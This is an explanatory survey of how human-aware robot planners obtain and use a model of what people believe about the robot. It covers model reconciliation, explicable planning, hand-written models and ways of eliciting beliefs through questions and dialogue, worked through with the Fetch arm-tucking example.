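# Where planners get their model of what people believe about the robot

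## What the human mental model is and what planners use it for

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds sequences of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Human-aware planning extends it to robots and software that act in front of people. Such a robot needs a description of its task, as any planner does, and also a description of what the people around it believe about the robot: what it can do, what its actions require and what it is trying to achieve. Researchers call these beliefs the human mental model. A planner can use the model to choose behavior that people will find unsurprising, or it can keep the behavior that is best for the task and work out which facts people would need to know to understand it.

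Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, set out most of the theory, much of it developed by their own group at Arizona State University. In their account, surprise depends on the observer's beliefs, not on how good the behavior is. People are surprised, for example, when a toddler makes an optimal chess move. They also explain why the model is harder to obtain for some robots than for others. When a robot only has to move between two points, its designers can reasonably assume that people expect a nearly straight path. For tasks that mix several kinds of action, designers have no such default and need another source for people's expectations.

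### A robot that must tuck its arm

Fetch is a mobile robot that has to tuck its arm and lower its torso before it drives, because otherwise it may topple. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) bases its main example on this requirement, which is not obvious to someone steering the robot.

A planning model has five parts: a set of facts that can be true or false, such as "the arm is tucked", a set of actions, a cost for each action, an initial state and a goal. Each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before it can run) and effects (facts that it makes true or false). A plan is a sequence of actions, and it is valid if each action's preconditions hold just before it runs and the goal holds at the end. An optimal plan is a valid plan with the lowest total cost.

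In the example, the robot and a block are at location 1, the robot's hand is empty, and the goal is to have the block at location 2. The robot and the observer agree on all of that. They differ on the actions:

| Action | Robot model | What the observer believes |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Needs the arm tucked and the torso lowered | Needs neither |
| Tuck | Tucks the arm and lowers the torso | Tucks the arm only |
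| Crouch | Lowers the torso | Lowers the torso |

Suppose every action has a cost of 1. The robot's optimal plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down, at a cost of 4. The observer expects the robot to pick up the block, move and put the block down, at a cost of 3, and so sees tucking as unnecessary.

### Three models, one of them an estimate

The table leaves something out. Its right-hand column lists what the observer believes, and the robot has no direct access to that. The robot plans with an estimate of the column, so there are three models in play:

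- the robot model, written $\mathcal{M}^R$;
- the human mental model, written $\mathcal{M}^R_h$, which is what the person believes the robot model to be;
- the assumed human model, written $\widetilde{\mathcal{M}}^R_h$, which is the robot's estimate of the person's beliefs.

Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, describe the estimate as second-order theory of mind, the robot's view of the observer's view of the robot. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, first give the estimate its own symbol but then use $\mathcal{M}^R_h$ for both the person's beliefs and the estimate, reasoning that the estimate is all the robot has. This keeps the algebra short but hides the fact that the two can differ. If the estimate is wrong, a planner can satisfy every formula below and still puzzle the person.

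To help someone or keep out of the way, a robot needs a model of that person's own goals and abilities, which is separate from the person's beliefs about the robot and the planner's estimate of those beliefs. A warehouse worker can know her own job perfectly and be quite wrong about how Fetch drives. A person's mental model can also include beliefs about things other than what actions do. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) assumes that a user has a mental model of the world as well as of the robot's capabilities, so the user and the robot may disagree only about where a cup is.

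### Changing the plan to fit the beliefs

Explicable planning takes the person's beliefs as fixed and adjusts the behavior. Among the plans that are valid in the robot model, the planner looks for the one closest to something the person expects:

$$\min_{\pi \in \Pi(\mathcal{M}^R)} \; \min_{\pi' \in \Pi_{\text{exp}}} D(\pi, \pi')$$

Here $\Pi(\mathcal{M}^R)$ is the set of valid robot plans, $\Pi_{\text{exp}}$ is the set of plans the person expects, and $D$ measures the distance between plans. The distance might be the number of actions on which two plans differ, but a common choice is the difference in cost. If the person expects an optimal plan, the distance is $C(\pi, \mathcal{M}^R_h) - C^*_{\mathcal{M}^R_h}$, which is the cost of the robot's plan minus the cost of an optimal plan, both computed in the person's model of the robot.

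The planner has to search within the robot's model because people may expect the robot to do things it cannot. With Fetch, for example, only the tuck action tucks the arm, so every valid plan includes it and costs at least 4 in the observer's model. The best plan in that model costs 3, so any plan the robot can carry out will cost at least 1 more than the best.

By a looser standard, Fetch's plan needs no explanation. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) defines the most basic version of explicable planning as finding the lowest-cost plan that is valid in both models. Fetch's four-step plan qualifies because the observer thinks tucking is pointless but has no reason to think it would make the plan fail. Whether Fetch's behavior needs explaining therefore depends on whether people object to useless steps or only to impossible ones, which the formalism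 cannot determine.

Conforming can also require extra work. In the search-and-rescue example from the same paper, a robot crosses a damaged building while a commander follows on an outdated map. The commander wrongly believes that one passage is blocked and another is clear. The robot can avoid the disagreement by taking a third route, where both maps show rubble that it can move. The commander will accept that route as workable, but clearing the rubble takes extra work, and the plan is not optimal in either model.

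### Changing the beliefs to fit the plan

Model reconciliation works the other way round. The robot keeps a plan $\pi^*$ that is optimal in its own model and looks for a set of facts $\mathcal{E}$, all of them true of the robot model, that would make the plan optimal for the person too:

$$C(\pi^*, \mathcal{M}^R_h + \mathcal{E}) = C^*_{\mathcal{M}^R_h + \mathcal{E}}$$

The expression $\mathcal{M}^R_h + \mathcal{E}$ is the person's model after they learn the facts. The condition requires that the person, using this updated model, can find no lower-cost plan than the robot's. Facts can remove beliefs as well as add them. For example, the rescue robot would tell its commander that the supposedly clear passage is blocked and that the supposedly blocked one is clear.

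In their 2017 paper, Chakraborti and colleagues defined an explanation as any set of facts that narrows the cost gap, and a complete explanation as one that closes it. Listing every difference between the two models is always complete but may be very long. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of facts that closes the gap, or the set that takes the least effort to convey if some messages take more effort than others.

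For Fetch, the robot only needs to explain that moving requires a tucked arm. Once the observer knows this, the three-step plan is no longer valid, and the best remaining plan costs 4, the same as the robot's. Neither of the other two differences between the models would be enough alone. If the robot says only that tucking also lowers the torso, the three-step plan remains valid and tucking still looks unnecessary. If it says only that moving requires a lowered torso, the observer expects a crouch, because she does not know that tucking lowers the torso, and she concludes that the robot's plan cannot work.

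To find such a set, the algorithm in the 2017 paper searches through models instead of states of the world. It starts from the assumed human model, changes one fact at a time toward the robot model, and checks after each change whether $\pi^*$ has become optimal. Each check requires solving a planning problem. Three differences between the models allow 8 combinations and twenty allow more than a million, so the paper also offers approximations that replace the optimality check with tests that take less computation.

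A minimal explanation can also stop working when the observer learns more about the robot. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of an observer of Fetch who has accepted the fact about the arm and later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso. She now thinks the robot must both tuck and crouch, so the plan no longer makes sense to her. A longer explanation avoids this by telling her that tucking lowers the torso and that moving requires it lowered. No further true fact about the robot can invalidate that explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues call the shortest explanation with this property minimally monotonic.

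*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether a plan has to be optimal to count as explained. It adds that optimal planning is undecidable for hybrid systems, which mix discrete actions with continuous change, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. For such systems, a robot could not check the condition above in general, however well it knew the person's beliefs.

### From beliefs to expectations

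The condition also depends on an assumption about how people turn their beliefs into an expected plan. A mental model consists of beliefs about actions, costs and goals, whereas surprise is a reaction to behavior, so a planner needs this assumption to predict surprise from the model.

The simplest assumption is an optimal observer, who works out an optimal plan in her own model and expects the robot to follow it, or any other optimal plan if several tie. The 2017 paper makes this explicit by giving the person the same planning ability as the planner. The assumption is harmless for a task of three or four steps but hard to believe for a schedule of two hundred. Sreedharan and colleagues concede that people are not perfectly rational, but say that explanations computed on this assumption have still proved useful. In one study they cite, participants judged a simulated robot's routes through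 a building and could ask for facts missing from their floor map. Most correctly identified whether the routes were valid and optimal. That is encouraging, but people can find the shortest way across a map by eye, so this is about the most favorable case for the assumption one could pick.

The usual alternative is a noisily rational observer. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, has people expect a sequence of robot actions with probability proportional to the exponential of the reward they believe it earns the robot. Written with costs, this becomes

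$$P(\pi) \propto e^{-\beta\, C(\pi,\, \mathcal{M}^R_h)}$$

The observer considers good plans likely and slightly worse ones somewhat less likely, but doesn't rule out any feasible plan. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* that $\beta$ connects the two kinds of observer. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the formula describes an observer who expects the robot to act optimally. When $\beta$ is zero, it describes one who expects the robot to act at random.

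The value of $\beta$ strongly affects how odd tucking seems to the observer. Before any explanation, Fetch's plan costs one unit more under her model than the plan she expected. With $\beta = 1$ she considers Fetch's plan about 37% as likely as the expected plan, and with $\beta = 3$ about 5%. Her beliefs about Fetch are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from $\beta$, which does not describe Fetch.

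Planners can also use different quantities inside the exponential. Persiani and Hellström, whose planner selects actions that reveal the robot's goal to an observer, divide the cost of the best plan for a goal by the cost of the best plan that includes the actions seen so far. One wasted step lowers this ratio to 3/4 in Fetch's task, but only to 30/31 in a task that should take thirty steps. Under the cost formula, a wasted step counts the same in both tasks.

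Weak evidence suggests that people behave more like the noisy observer than like someone measuring the distance to the best plan. If people spread their expectations over many plans, a detour should surprise them more when the robot has passed over many better options. Sreedharan and colleagues tested this in 2020 with two nearly identical maps, one of which allowed more routes to the goal. Participants rated the robot's path from 0 (completely expected) to 10 (completely surprising). The average was 8.2 on the map with more routes and 7.6 on the other (p = 0.04). The evidence is weak because only 22 responses passed the comprehension check and the difference is small, but a measure based on distance alone predicts no difference.

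The same paper also lets the observer consider the hypothesis that none of her models of the robot is right, perhaps because the robot has malfunctioned. Explicability is then the combined probability she assigns to all her other models after watching the robot. For example, someone who sees Fetch fold its arm for no apparent reason may just decide that the robot is broken, without concluding anything about tucking.

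A designer can also model what people expect without assuming that they plan. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) uses a function that lists, for each action, the actions people expect to follow it. Any other next action counts as surprising and triggers an explanation. For Fetch, the list after "pick up" would contain "move" but not "tuck". Such lists are easy to write and can differ from one user to the next. But they don't record why people expect an action, so a robot could not use them to work out that the fact about the arm would make tucking expected, and someone would have to edit the list.

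### Four questions about any source of the model

Ways of obtaining a human model differ in what they can offer a planner, and four questions bring out most of the differences.

- What data does it need? It may be an engineer's knowledge of the job, a user's answers to questions, or hundreds of plans that people have labeled step by step.
- What form does the output take? A full set of action definitions, like the right-hand column of the Fetch table, supports both explicable planning and model reconciliation. A label of "expected" or "unexpected" for each step supports much less.
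- Does it predict the effect of an explanation? A planner with a good enough model can tell before speaking that the fact about the arm will satisfy the observer and that the fact about the torso will backfire.
- How would anyone notice that it is wrong? If the observer had known about tucking all along, she might listen politely to an explanation she did not need, and nothing in Fetch's planner would register the mistake.

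## Models written by hand

Much of the work on model reconciliation starts from a human model that the researchers wrote themselves. This takes no data and yields a full set of action definitions, but it is hard to know whether anyone holds the beliefs the researchers wrote down.

### Copying the robot model and changing it

Planning researchers often write models in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a text format that lists each action's preconditions and effects. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) points out that people don't hold their beliefs in PDDL. The paper's "mental model" is a copy of the robot's own planning problem, changed wherever the person's beliefs are assumed to differ.

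For Fetch, deleting two preconditions of the move action and one effect of the tuck action from the copied file produces the observer's column in the earlier table.

Designers can change costs and initial facts in the same way. Suppose the observer thinks tucking takes no effort, so it costs 0 in her model. Fetch's plan then costs 3, the same as the plan she expected, and it needs no explanation even though she still sees no point in tucking. In the search-and-rescue example, the designer writes the commander's outdated map as a list of which passages are clear or blocked at the start. If a person has never heard of an action, the designer can leave it in the copy and give it a precondition that nothing can satisfy, which keeps the two lists of actions the same length.

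### Searching one feature at a time

To compare the two files, the planner turns each into a set of features. A feature is a single statement about a model, such as "move has the precondition arm-tucked". Each initial fact, goal fact, precondition, effect and action cost gets its own feature. If $\Gamma(\mathcal{M})$ is the set of features of a model $\mathcal{M}$, the differences between the robot model and the assumed human model are

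$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}^R) \,\triangle\, \Gamma(\widetilde{\mathcal{M}}^R_h)$$

where $\triangle$ picks out the features that appear in one set but not in both. For Fetch there are three, one for each deletion.

At each step, the search algorithm described earlier either adds one feature that only the robot model has or removes one that the robot model lacks, so an explanation can never include a statement that is false in the robot model. Sreedharan and colleagues note that without this restriction, a robot could give explanations it knows to be untrue.

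The algorithm checks models in order of how many changes they contain, so the first one in which the robot's plan is optimal gives the smallest explanation. With Fetch, it stops at a model with one change, in which moving requires a tucked arm.

When several candidates contain the same number of changes, the algorithm first tries those that affect an action in the robot's plan or in the plan the person currently expects. A change to any other action cannot affect which of those two plans is better. On four problems from BlocksWorld, a standard test domain about stacking blocks, this ordering cut search time by 29% to 66%. It made little difference in two other domains, Rover and Logistics.

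The algorithm finds the longer kind of explanation, which stays valid whatever else the person learns about the robot, by searching in the opposite direction. It starts from the robot model and withdraws true facts, looking for the largest set the robot can safely leave unsaid. The facts it cannot withdraw are the explanation. If leaving out a set of facts spoils the plan, leaving out more will not repair it, so the algorithm can skip every larger set that contains it. In four BlocksWorld problems with ten differences, and so 1,024 possible models, it examined between 32 and 128 models.

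Search times still rise steeply with the number of differences. Sreedharan and colleagues report that finding a minimally complete explanation in BlocksWorld took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences, and from 48 seconds to almost two hours with ten. The share of differences that matter also varies by task. In Rover, one or two facts out of ten were enough to explain a plan, whereas in Logistics the exact search needed four or five out of five. A designer writing a human model for a task like Logistics probably has less room for wrong guesses.

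The human models in these tests were made by deleting preconditions and effects at random. This is a reasonable way to stress-test an algorithm, but people's misunderstandings are unlikely to be random. For example, hardly anyone would guess that a robot needs to lower its torso to drive, though nearly everyone knows that it needs a free hand to pick up a block.

### When a designer can claim to know the beliefs

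Everything so far assumes that the planner has an exact copy of the human mental model. Sreedharan and colleagues call this "hard to achieve in practice" and have suggested only a few kinds of cases where it might be true.

Chakraborti and colleagues usually use search and rescue as their example. The robot and its commander both start with the blueprint of the building. As the robot explores, it records where rubble has closed a passage or a collapsed wall has opened one. If the commander has learned nothing in the meantime, her model is still the original blueprint, and the entries in the robot's log are exactly the differences between her model and the robot's. They accept that the availability of the human model may be a strong assumption in other settings, but argue that teams of this kind do begin with a shared model.

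The argument works for the map at the start of the mission, provided the commander has read the map correctly, gets no news from anyone else and draws no conclusions from watching the robot drive through a passage she thought was blocked. It doesn't cover her beliefs about what the robot can do. Sreedharan and colleagues themselves use the same building for an example in which the robot has lost the use of its hands and the commander has not heard. The robot is unsure what she believes about two passages, about its hands, and about whether clearing rubble takes a hand. These four unknowns make sixteen possible human models, and the robot can't tell from the shared blueprint which one is hers.

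Training might also justify the assumption. An employer who puts every operator through the same course on Fetch could write the human model from the syllabus. If the course covered the requirement to tuck the arm, that requirement would no longer be on the list of differences and would not need explaining. But operators may forget some of the course within six months, and visitors and passers-by near the robot may never have taken it.

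### A simplified model for a typical user

Where there is neither a shared starting point nor any earlier data, a designer can assume a typical user. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest giving this person a simplified version of the robot model. The designer picks a set of facts $\Lambda$ and erases them from every state $s$:

$$f_\Lambda(s) = s \setminus \Lambda$$

Every step the robot can take must remain possible after the erasure, so each valid robot plan has a counterpart in the simplified model. Erasing everything leaves an empty model, which represents someone who knows nothing about the robot. Sreedharan and colleagues observe that LIME, a popular method for explaining the output of machine-learning models, fits their framework if one assumes the user's model is empty.

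Erasing "the arm is tucked" and "the torso is lowered" from Fetch's model produces the model of a novice who thinks the robot can drive off without tucking or crouching first. This novice is similar to the observer in the table but knows less. The observer knows that the tuck action tucks the arm, while in the novice's model tucking and crouching have no effect.

This kind of simplification can only represent people as too optimistic. Any plan that works for the robot also works in the simplified model, so the novice never thinks a possible plan is impossible. The rescue commander does make that mistake because she believes a clear passage is blocked, and no choice of $\Lambda$ can reproduce her map. A simplified model is therefore a poor fit for people who believe something false, though it suits those who are only missing details.

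Designers still have a reason to guess what a typical user believes. A designer could avoid guessing by allowing for every human model that the robot's vocabulary can express, but Sreedharan and colleagues think explanations that covered all of them would rarely be concise. They expect assuming a typical user to work better when the person is willing to interact, partly because the robot can infer how simplified her model is from the alternative plan she proposes. An explanation pitched at the wrong level can confuse or overload people, which is why a doctor explains the same diagnosis differently to patients and colleagues.

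### Installing the model in experiments

Unlike designers, experimenters can avoid the problem by giving participants the beliefs they want them to have. Chakraborti and colleagues did this with maps in two studies of a simulated search-and-rescue mission.

In a study by Chakraborti and colleagues, 22 participants played the role of the robot. Each saw the true map next to a teammate's outdated one, so they didn't have to guess what the teammate believed, and marked changes on the outdated map to justify 12 routes. When the instructions asked them to show that each route was correct and optimal, participants mostly listed every difference between the maps. When the instructions also asked for as little information as possible, most produced minimally complete explanations. The researchers had primed participants to annotate the map, so the study is better evidence about how much people say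 than about whether they would choose to explain by pointing out differences.

The other study, mentioned earlier, put 27 people in the commander's place, and most of them judged the robot's routes correctly after asking for missing facts. Participants earned 50 points for a correct verdict, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for each explanation they requested. In theory, people should ask only when a route looks worse than the best one on their own map. Around 40% of the time, participants did not ask when they should have by this standard, and about a third of the time they asked about routes that were already optimal on their map. An earlier version of the paper, also by Chakraborti and colleagues, reports that participants seemed to fall into two groups, one much readier to ask than the other.

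Chakraborti and colleagues attribute the unnecessary questions to a scoring scheme that rewarded caution and to the effort of working out the best route. The briefing may have contributed too. It told participants that their map might differ from the robot's, and someone who has heard this believes only that her map is roughly right, which gives her a reason to ask about a route that looks perfect. The planner's model of her beliefs included the map but not this doubt, so the experimenters may have slightly misjudged beliefs that they themselves had given participants.

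Briefings can also fail outright. In the study of participants as explainers, Chakraborti and colleagues discarded data from five more people who had misread the instructions. The paper doesn't describe any test before the main task that asked participants what they thought the robot could do. A short one could catch such failures. The comprehension check in the 2020 study of surprise ratings served a similar purpose.

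These studies test whether an explanation works on people who hold certain beliefs. They don't test whether designers correctly guess what people believe without a briefing, and Chakraborti and colleagues say that they consider only known models. Checking a designer's guess would require asking unbriefed people what they think Fetch must do before it drives, and comparing their answers with the designer's file.

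### Whether one default can serve for different robots

A designer who writes one default model for all users might also hope to reuse it across robots. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (Kopecka and Such, 2025) provides some evidence on this. Kopecka and Such showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots, with 60 people per robot, and let them form their own impressions. Toyota's Human Support Robot, which has a single arm and gripper, scores about 10 out of 100 for human likeness in a public database of robot images. The small humanoid Nao scores 46, and Nadine, built to look like a woman, scores 97.

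All participants read that the robot was an autonomous household helper. Each then saw ten chores, drawn at random from 26, and wrote the explanation they would expect the robot to give for each. Kopecka and Such sorted the 1,800 explanations by whether they attributed mental capacities to the robot, such as thinking, wanting or perceiving.

| Robot | Human likeness (0–100) | Explanations attributing mental capacities |
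|---|---|---|
| Human Support Robot | 9.85 | 64% |
| Nao | 45.92 | 72% |
| Nadine | 96.95 | 74% |

The correlation between human likeness and the number of such explanations per person was positive but weak (ρ = 0.176, p = 0.018). Squaring ρ suggests that appearance accounts for about 3% of the variation in ranks. People also expected the more human-like robots to refer less often to a request from the user (ρ = −0.157, p = 0.035). The study was exploratory and did not correct for the many correlations it tested, so results this close to the 0.05 threshold could easily be chance. It also used only one robot at each level of human likeness, so any other peculiarity of Nadine or Nao could explain the results.

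The percentages are high partly because the definition of attributing a mental capacity to the robot is broad. "The fridge was empty" counts, because the robot must have perceived the fridge. Only four explanations mentioned feelings, and only two mentioned a choice between alternatives.

Going by these numbers, a single default would predict fairly well what style of explanation people expect, whatever the robot looks like. But the numbers reveal very little about the beliefs that a planning model contains, because nobody asked participants what the robots could do or what their actions required. A designer could not learn from them, for example, whether people expect Nadine to tuck her arms before moving. Kopecka and Such even left out chores like making the bed, because people might have thought the Human Support Robot physically unable to do them. That was sensible for their purposes,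 but those are the chores where appearance would be most likely to change beliefs about preconditions and effects.

### Precision, effort and the people it has to fit

The main argument for writing the model by hand is precision. If the action definitions are complete, a planner can prove that a set of facts makes the plan optimal and that no smaller set would. The proof holds for the assumed model, but not necessarily for the person. An engineer who disagrees with a line can find and change it. The method also works on a robot's first day, before anyone has watched it act.

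A complete model also lets a planner weigh the explanation its best plan would need against the added plan cost of doing what people expect. On the maps in Chakraborti and colleagues' study, the robot's optimal plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 facts of explanation. Plans that were optimal on the participant's map needed no explanation but had a cost of 16.

The most obvious objection to writing these models by hand is that it takes a lot of work. Someone has to go through the robot model feature by feature and judge whether a typical person knows each one, usually from experience alone. The engineers who understand the robot well enough to do this are also the least likely to remember not knowing about the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues defend the assumption for search and rescue, but they say in the same paper that mental models for task planning are hard to acquire and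 have to be learned.

Copying and deleting also requires the robot to have a model worth copying, in terms that people share. An observer can see and name a condition such as "the arm is tucked." Sreedharan and colleagues warn in their book that many systems trained on data develop internal representations that don't translate directly into human vocabulary. If Fetch had learned to drive by trial and error and kept its arm in because that had worked before, its software might contain no line about the arm for a designer to delete. The model could also use the right vocabulary but have the wrong level of detail for the listener.

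People also differ, and a single file describes only one of them. Sreedharan and colleagues deal with a group by merging its members' models. Features in every model count as known, and features in only some count as uncertain. The planner then checks the plan against two extreme versions of the merged model. In the most permissive version, every uncertain fact that would help is true and every uncertain precondition is absent. In the most restrictive version, those facts are false and those preconditions are present. If the plan is optimal in the permissive version and can be carried out in the restrictive one, it is optimal for everybody. With sixteen models, this took 292 seconds, compared with 936 seconds for finding a separate explanation for each.

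In one example, a robot has to collect tools from a teammate inside the building on its way to a survey point. The teammate and the commander outside share two mistakes about the map, and the teammate also believes that the last corridor is blocked. The planner finds three corrections that satisfy both people, including one that the commander did not need.

Such surplus can be large. In tests on thirty problems, where the planner was uncertain about one person's beliefs rather than a group's, the explanations contained 112 facts in total, and 51 of them concerned features that the planner was unsure about and the person might already have known. Sreedharan and colleagues think such redundant information can annoy people and reduce their trust in the robot. Tailoring the message to each listener would avoid the surplus, but the designer would have to write a correct model of each one.

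## Asking the person: questions, expected alternatives and dialogue

A robot that can talk to a person can ask what she believes instead of relying on a designer's guess. She also often reveals some of her beliefs unprompted when she asks why the robot did one thing and not another.

### What a "why not" question gives away

Suppose the observer watches Fetch tuck its arm and asks, "Why not just pick up the block and drive?" Researchers call the plan she has in mind a foil. She presumably thinks it would work, which narrows down her beliefs. If Fetch knows only which three facts she may disagree with it about (the two requirements for moving, and whether tucking lowers the torso), it has eight candidate models of her. Her question rules out the six in which moving requires something her plan leaves out. The remaining two differ on whether tucking lowers the torso, but Fetch doesn't need to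 find out which is hers, because telling her that the arm must be tucked before moving makes its plan optimal in both.

Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) give an algorithm for this kind of inference in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*. They assume that the person holds one of the simplified models described earlier and that the robot doesn't know which. The algorithm arranges the possible simplifications in a lattice, with the full robot model at the bottom and one more fact removed at each step up.

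In one example, a Mars rover drives back to its lander to recharge before it samples a rock, and the operator asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock. Sampling requires a battery level above 75%. The operator may be unaware of up to four facts: three battery thresholds and whether the rover's sample store is full. The algorithm keeps only the models in which her plan would work, which leaves six, and then checks the two most simplified. Adding detail to a simplified model never makes a new plan possible, so a fact that rules out her plan in the most simplified models also rules it out in any more detailed model she might hold. Telling her about the 75% threshold is enough to show her that the plan fails, whichever of the six models she holds.

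Foils keep explanations short. On benchmark problems from the Rover domain with one foil each, the minimum-cost explanation changed an average of 3.6 details of the person's model, compared with 169 for telling her everything she might not know. With four foils, the exact search took 204 seconds. A version that repeatedly picks the fact that defeats the most remaining foils for its cost took 49 seconds, and its explanations had about 5% higher cost.

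The level of detail in a foil also indicates how much the person knows. In a demonstration on a real Fetch, the robot asks for help putting a jar of sugar on a high shelf. A novice asks why the robot can't do this alone, and the answer is that it can't reach. An expert suggests gripping the jar near the bottom, and the answer is that this grip would make the arm hit the table.

The method counts a foil as answered only when the foil becomes impossible, so it can't answer someone who proposes a workable but less efficient plan. It also can't represent false beliefs because it relies on simplified models, a limitation Sreedharan and colleagues leave to future work. A question may also not reveal a disagreement. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* has a separate category for this, as when a user asks why the robot can't pick up a thermos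 that it can pick up.

### How many answers separate eight models

If the observer asks nothing, Fetch can ask her. With $n$ yes-or-no answers, Fetch can distinguish at most $2^n$ models, so it needs three answers to separate eight. One question about each of the three facts is enough, because each answer halves the number of candidates.

But Fetch only needs to know what to explain, and for that two answers are enough. It first asks whether moving requires a lowered torso, and her answer determines the second question:

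| Does moving require a lowered torso? | Second question | Her answer | What Fetch should explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Does moving require a tucked arm? | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Does moving require a tucked arm? | No | Moving requires a tucked arm |
| Yes | Does tucking lower the torso? | Yes | Nothing |
| Yes | Does tucking lower the torso? | No | Tucking lowers the torso |

Each row covers two of the eight models. Fetch could skip the questions and state both facts in the last column, which would make its plan optimal in all eight. If the models are equally likely, asking two questions reduces the average number of facts Fetch has to state from two to a half. Many people would probably rather hear two facts than answer two questions. Asking makes more sense when the explanation would otherwise be long.

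In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues describe a planner that mixes questions with statements. In one example, the rescue robot asks the commander whether she knows that a certain passage has collapsed. If she does, its plan is already optimal in every model she might have, and it can stop there. If she doesn't, it has to give the full explanation anyway. An ordinary search for the cheapest strategy would never take this gamble, because it adds up the costs of both outcomes. The planner therefore scores a question by

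$$\min(h_1, h_2) + \gamma \max(h_1, h_2)$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the estimated costs of continuing after each answer. With $\gamma = 1$ this is the ordinary search, and with $\gamma = 0$ the planner considers only the better outcome.

Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that a robot using such questions takes advantage of what the person doesn't know, and that this might count as lying by omission. The wording causes a more practical problem, because asking the commander whether she is aware that the passage has collapsed tells her that it has. Her "yes" is therefore weak evidence of what she believed beforehand.

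### Questions that isolate one belief

People who have never thought about preconditions may still know how they would do a job. In *Model Elicitation through Direct Questioning*, Grover, Smith and Kambhampati (2020) therefore ask about small planning tasks. Each question gives a starting situation and a goal, and the robot infers something the person believes from the answer. For $n$ uncertain facts, the method needs at most $n$ questions.

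The paper's example also uses Fetch, with two uncertain facts: whether the person thinks moving requires a tucked arm, and whether she thinks it requires a lowered torso. The robot could ask how she would get it from room A to room B. The paper lists a different answer for each of the four models: move; crouch and move; tuck and move; or crouch, tuck and move. However, in the action definitions printed with the example, tucking also lowers the torso. Someone who believed in both requirements and planned optimally would therefore answer "tuck and move", as would someone who believed only in the arm requirement, so the robot couldn't tell from that answer which model was right.

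The algorithm is designed to avoid such confusion by testing one fact at a time. For each uncertain precondition, it

1. builds two models that differ only in that precondition and treat all the other uncertain ones as real;
2. makes the effects of the action in question the goal, so that a plan has to include the action;
3. puts the action's other preconditions into the starting situation and leaves out the one it is testing.

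Suppose the robot tells the person that its torso is already lowered and asks whether it can get to room B. She knows that it can tuck its arm, so she would say "yes" whether or not she thinks the arm must be tucked for it to move. If she knew of no way to tuck the arm, "no" would mean that she believes in this requirement. When a question can't separate the two beliefs like this, the robot proposes a plan, here driving straight to room B, and asks whether it would work. She would say "no" if she believes in the arm requirement and "yes" otherwise. The robot could also ask for her own plan and check whether it includes tucking. A full plan contains more information than a yes or no, so the algorithm can sometimes combine two tests into one question.

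Across four benchmark domains, combining tests saved less than one question on average. In Rover, with ten uncertain facts, the algorithm needed 9.4 questions and took about 30 seconds to generate them. A robot could prepare the questions in advance and ask them in any order.

The inference assumes that the person plans optimally and that her true model is among the candidates. If she worries about something the candidates leave out, such as a low battery, she might say that driving straight to room B wouldn't work, and the robot would wrongly record a belief about the arm. The experiments couldn't reveal such errors, because Grover and colleagues used the benchmark models to answer the questions.

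### Explaining first and learning from the objections

All the methods so far start with a list of possible human models. Ho and Tran (2022), in *On Model Reconciliation*, do without one. Their robot offers an explanation and learns about the person's model from her objections. They write both models as logic programs, which are sets of rules whose solutions correspond to plans. Their method rests on four assumptions:

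- the robot doesn't know the human model;
- both parties use the same vocabulary for actions and facts;
- messages always arrive intact;
- both parties are truthful.

They also take the human model to be an approximation of the robot model, which may have gaps and errors.

In each round, the robot sends a proposal that contains its optimal plan and a set of changes to the person's model. The first set is empty. She can respond in four ways:

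- she accepts, because the plan is optimal in her model with the changes made;
- she points out changes that she doesn't need, such as a fact she already knew;
- she objects that the plan can't work, and names the step that fails and the condition it lacks;
- she offers a cheaper plan.

If the person offers a more efficient plan, the robot tests it in its own model, finds the condition that makes it fail, and lists changes that could correct her mistake. If she says that the robot's plan can't work, it looks for an effect she doesn't know about or a precondition she wrongly thinks is required. It queues the resulting proposals and tries those with the fewest changes first.

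In one example from BlocksWorld, block A sits on block B and the goal is to have B on A. The robot plans to lift A off B, put A down, pick up B and stack it on A. The person would stack B on A in one step, because she doesn't know that the robot has to be holding a block to stack it. When the robot tells her, she suggests picking up B and stacking it. The robot explains that it can only pick up a block with nothing on top, and she accepts the four-step plan. Her model still lacks a precondition for lifting one block off another, but her best plan now has four steps as well, so the conversation doesn't reveal the gap, which could cause trouble in a different task.

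Ho and Tran claim that when a dialogue ends in agreement, the explanation is minimal, because the robot tries smaller ones first. They also claim that the dialogue will end in agreement whenever the robot's problem has a solution, but they only outline a proof. They tested the method on twelve problems from three domains, altering the human model in six ways, with a second program playing the person. The dialogues took one to seven rounds, and the explanations matched those of earlier systems that knew the human model. A short dialogue can still give the listener a lot to take in. In one Rover problem, the program playing the person accepted an explanation with 41 changes after three rounds.

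Ho and Tran define each reply relative to the person's original model, so the minimality claim also depends on her forgetting the earlier proposals, which people can't do. With Fetch, after the observer suggests her three-step plan, the robot can try either of two one-fact corrections, that moving requires a tucked arm or that moving requires a lowered torso. Suppose it tries the torso first. She objects that nothing in its plan lowers the torso, so the robot then offers only the fact about the arm. The program would accept this, but a person would still remember the fact about the torso, which undoes the explanation about the arm, as described earlier.

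### Instructions as evidence of expectations

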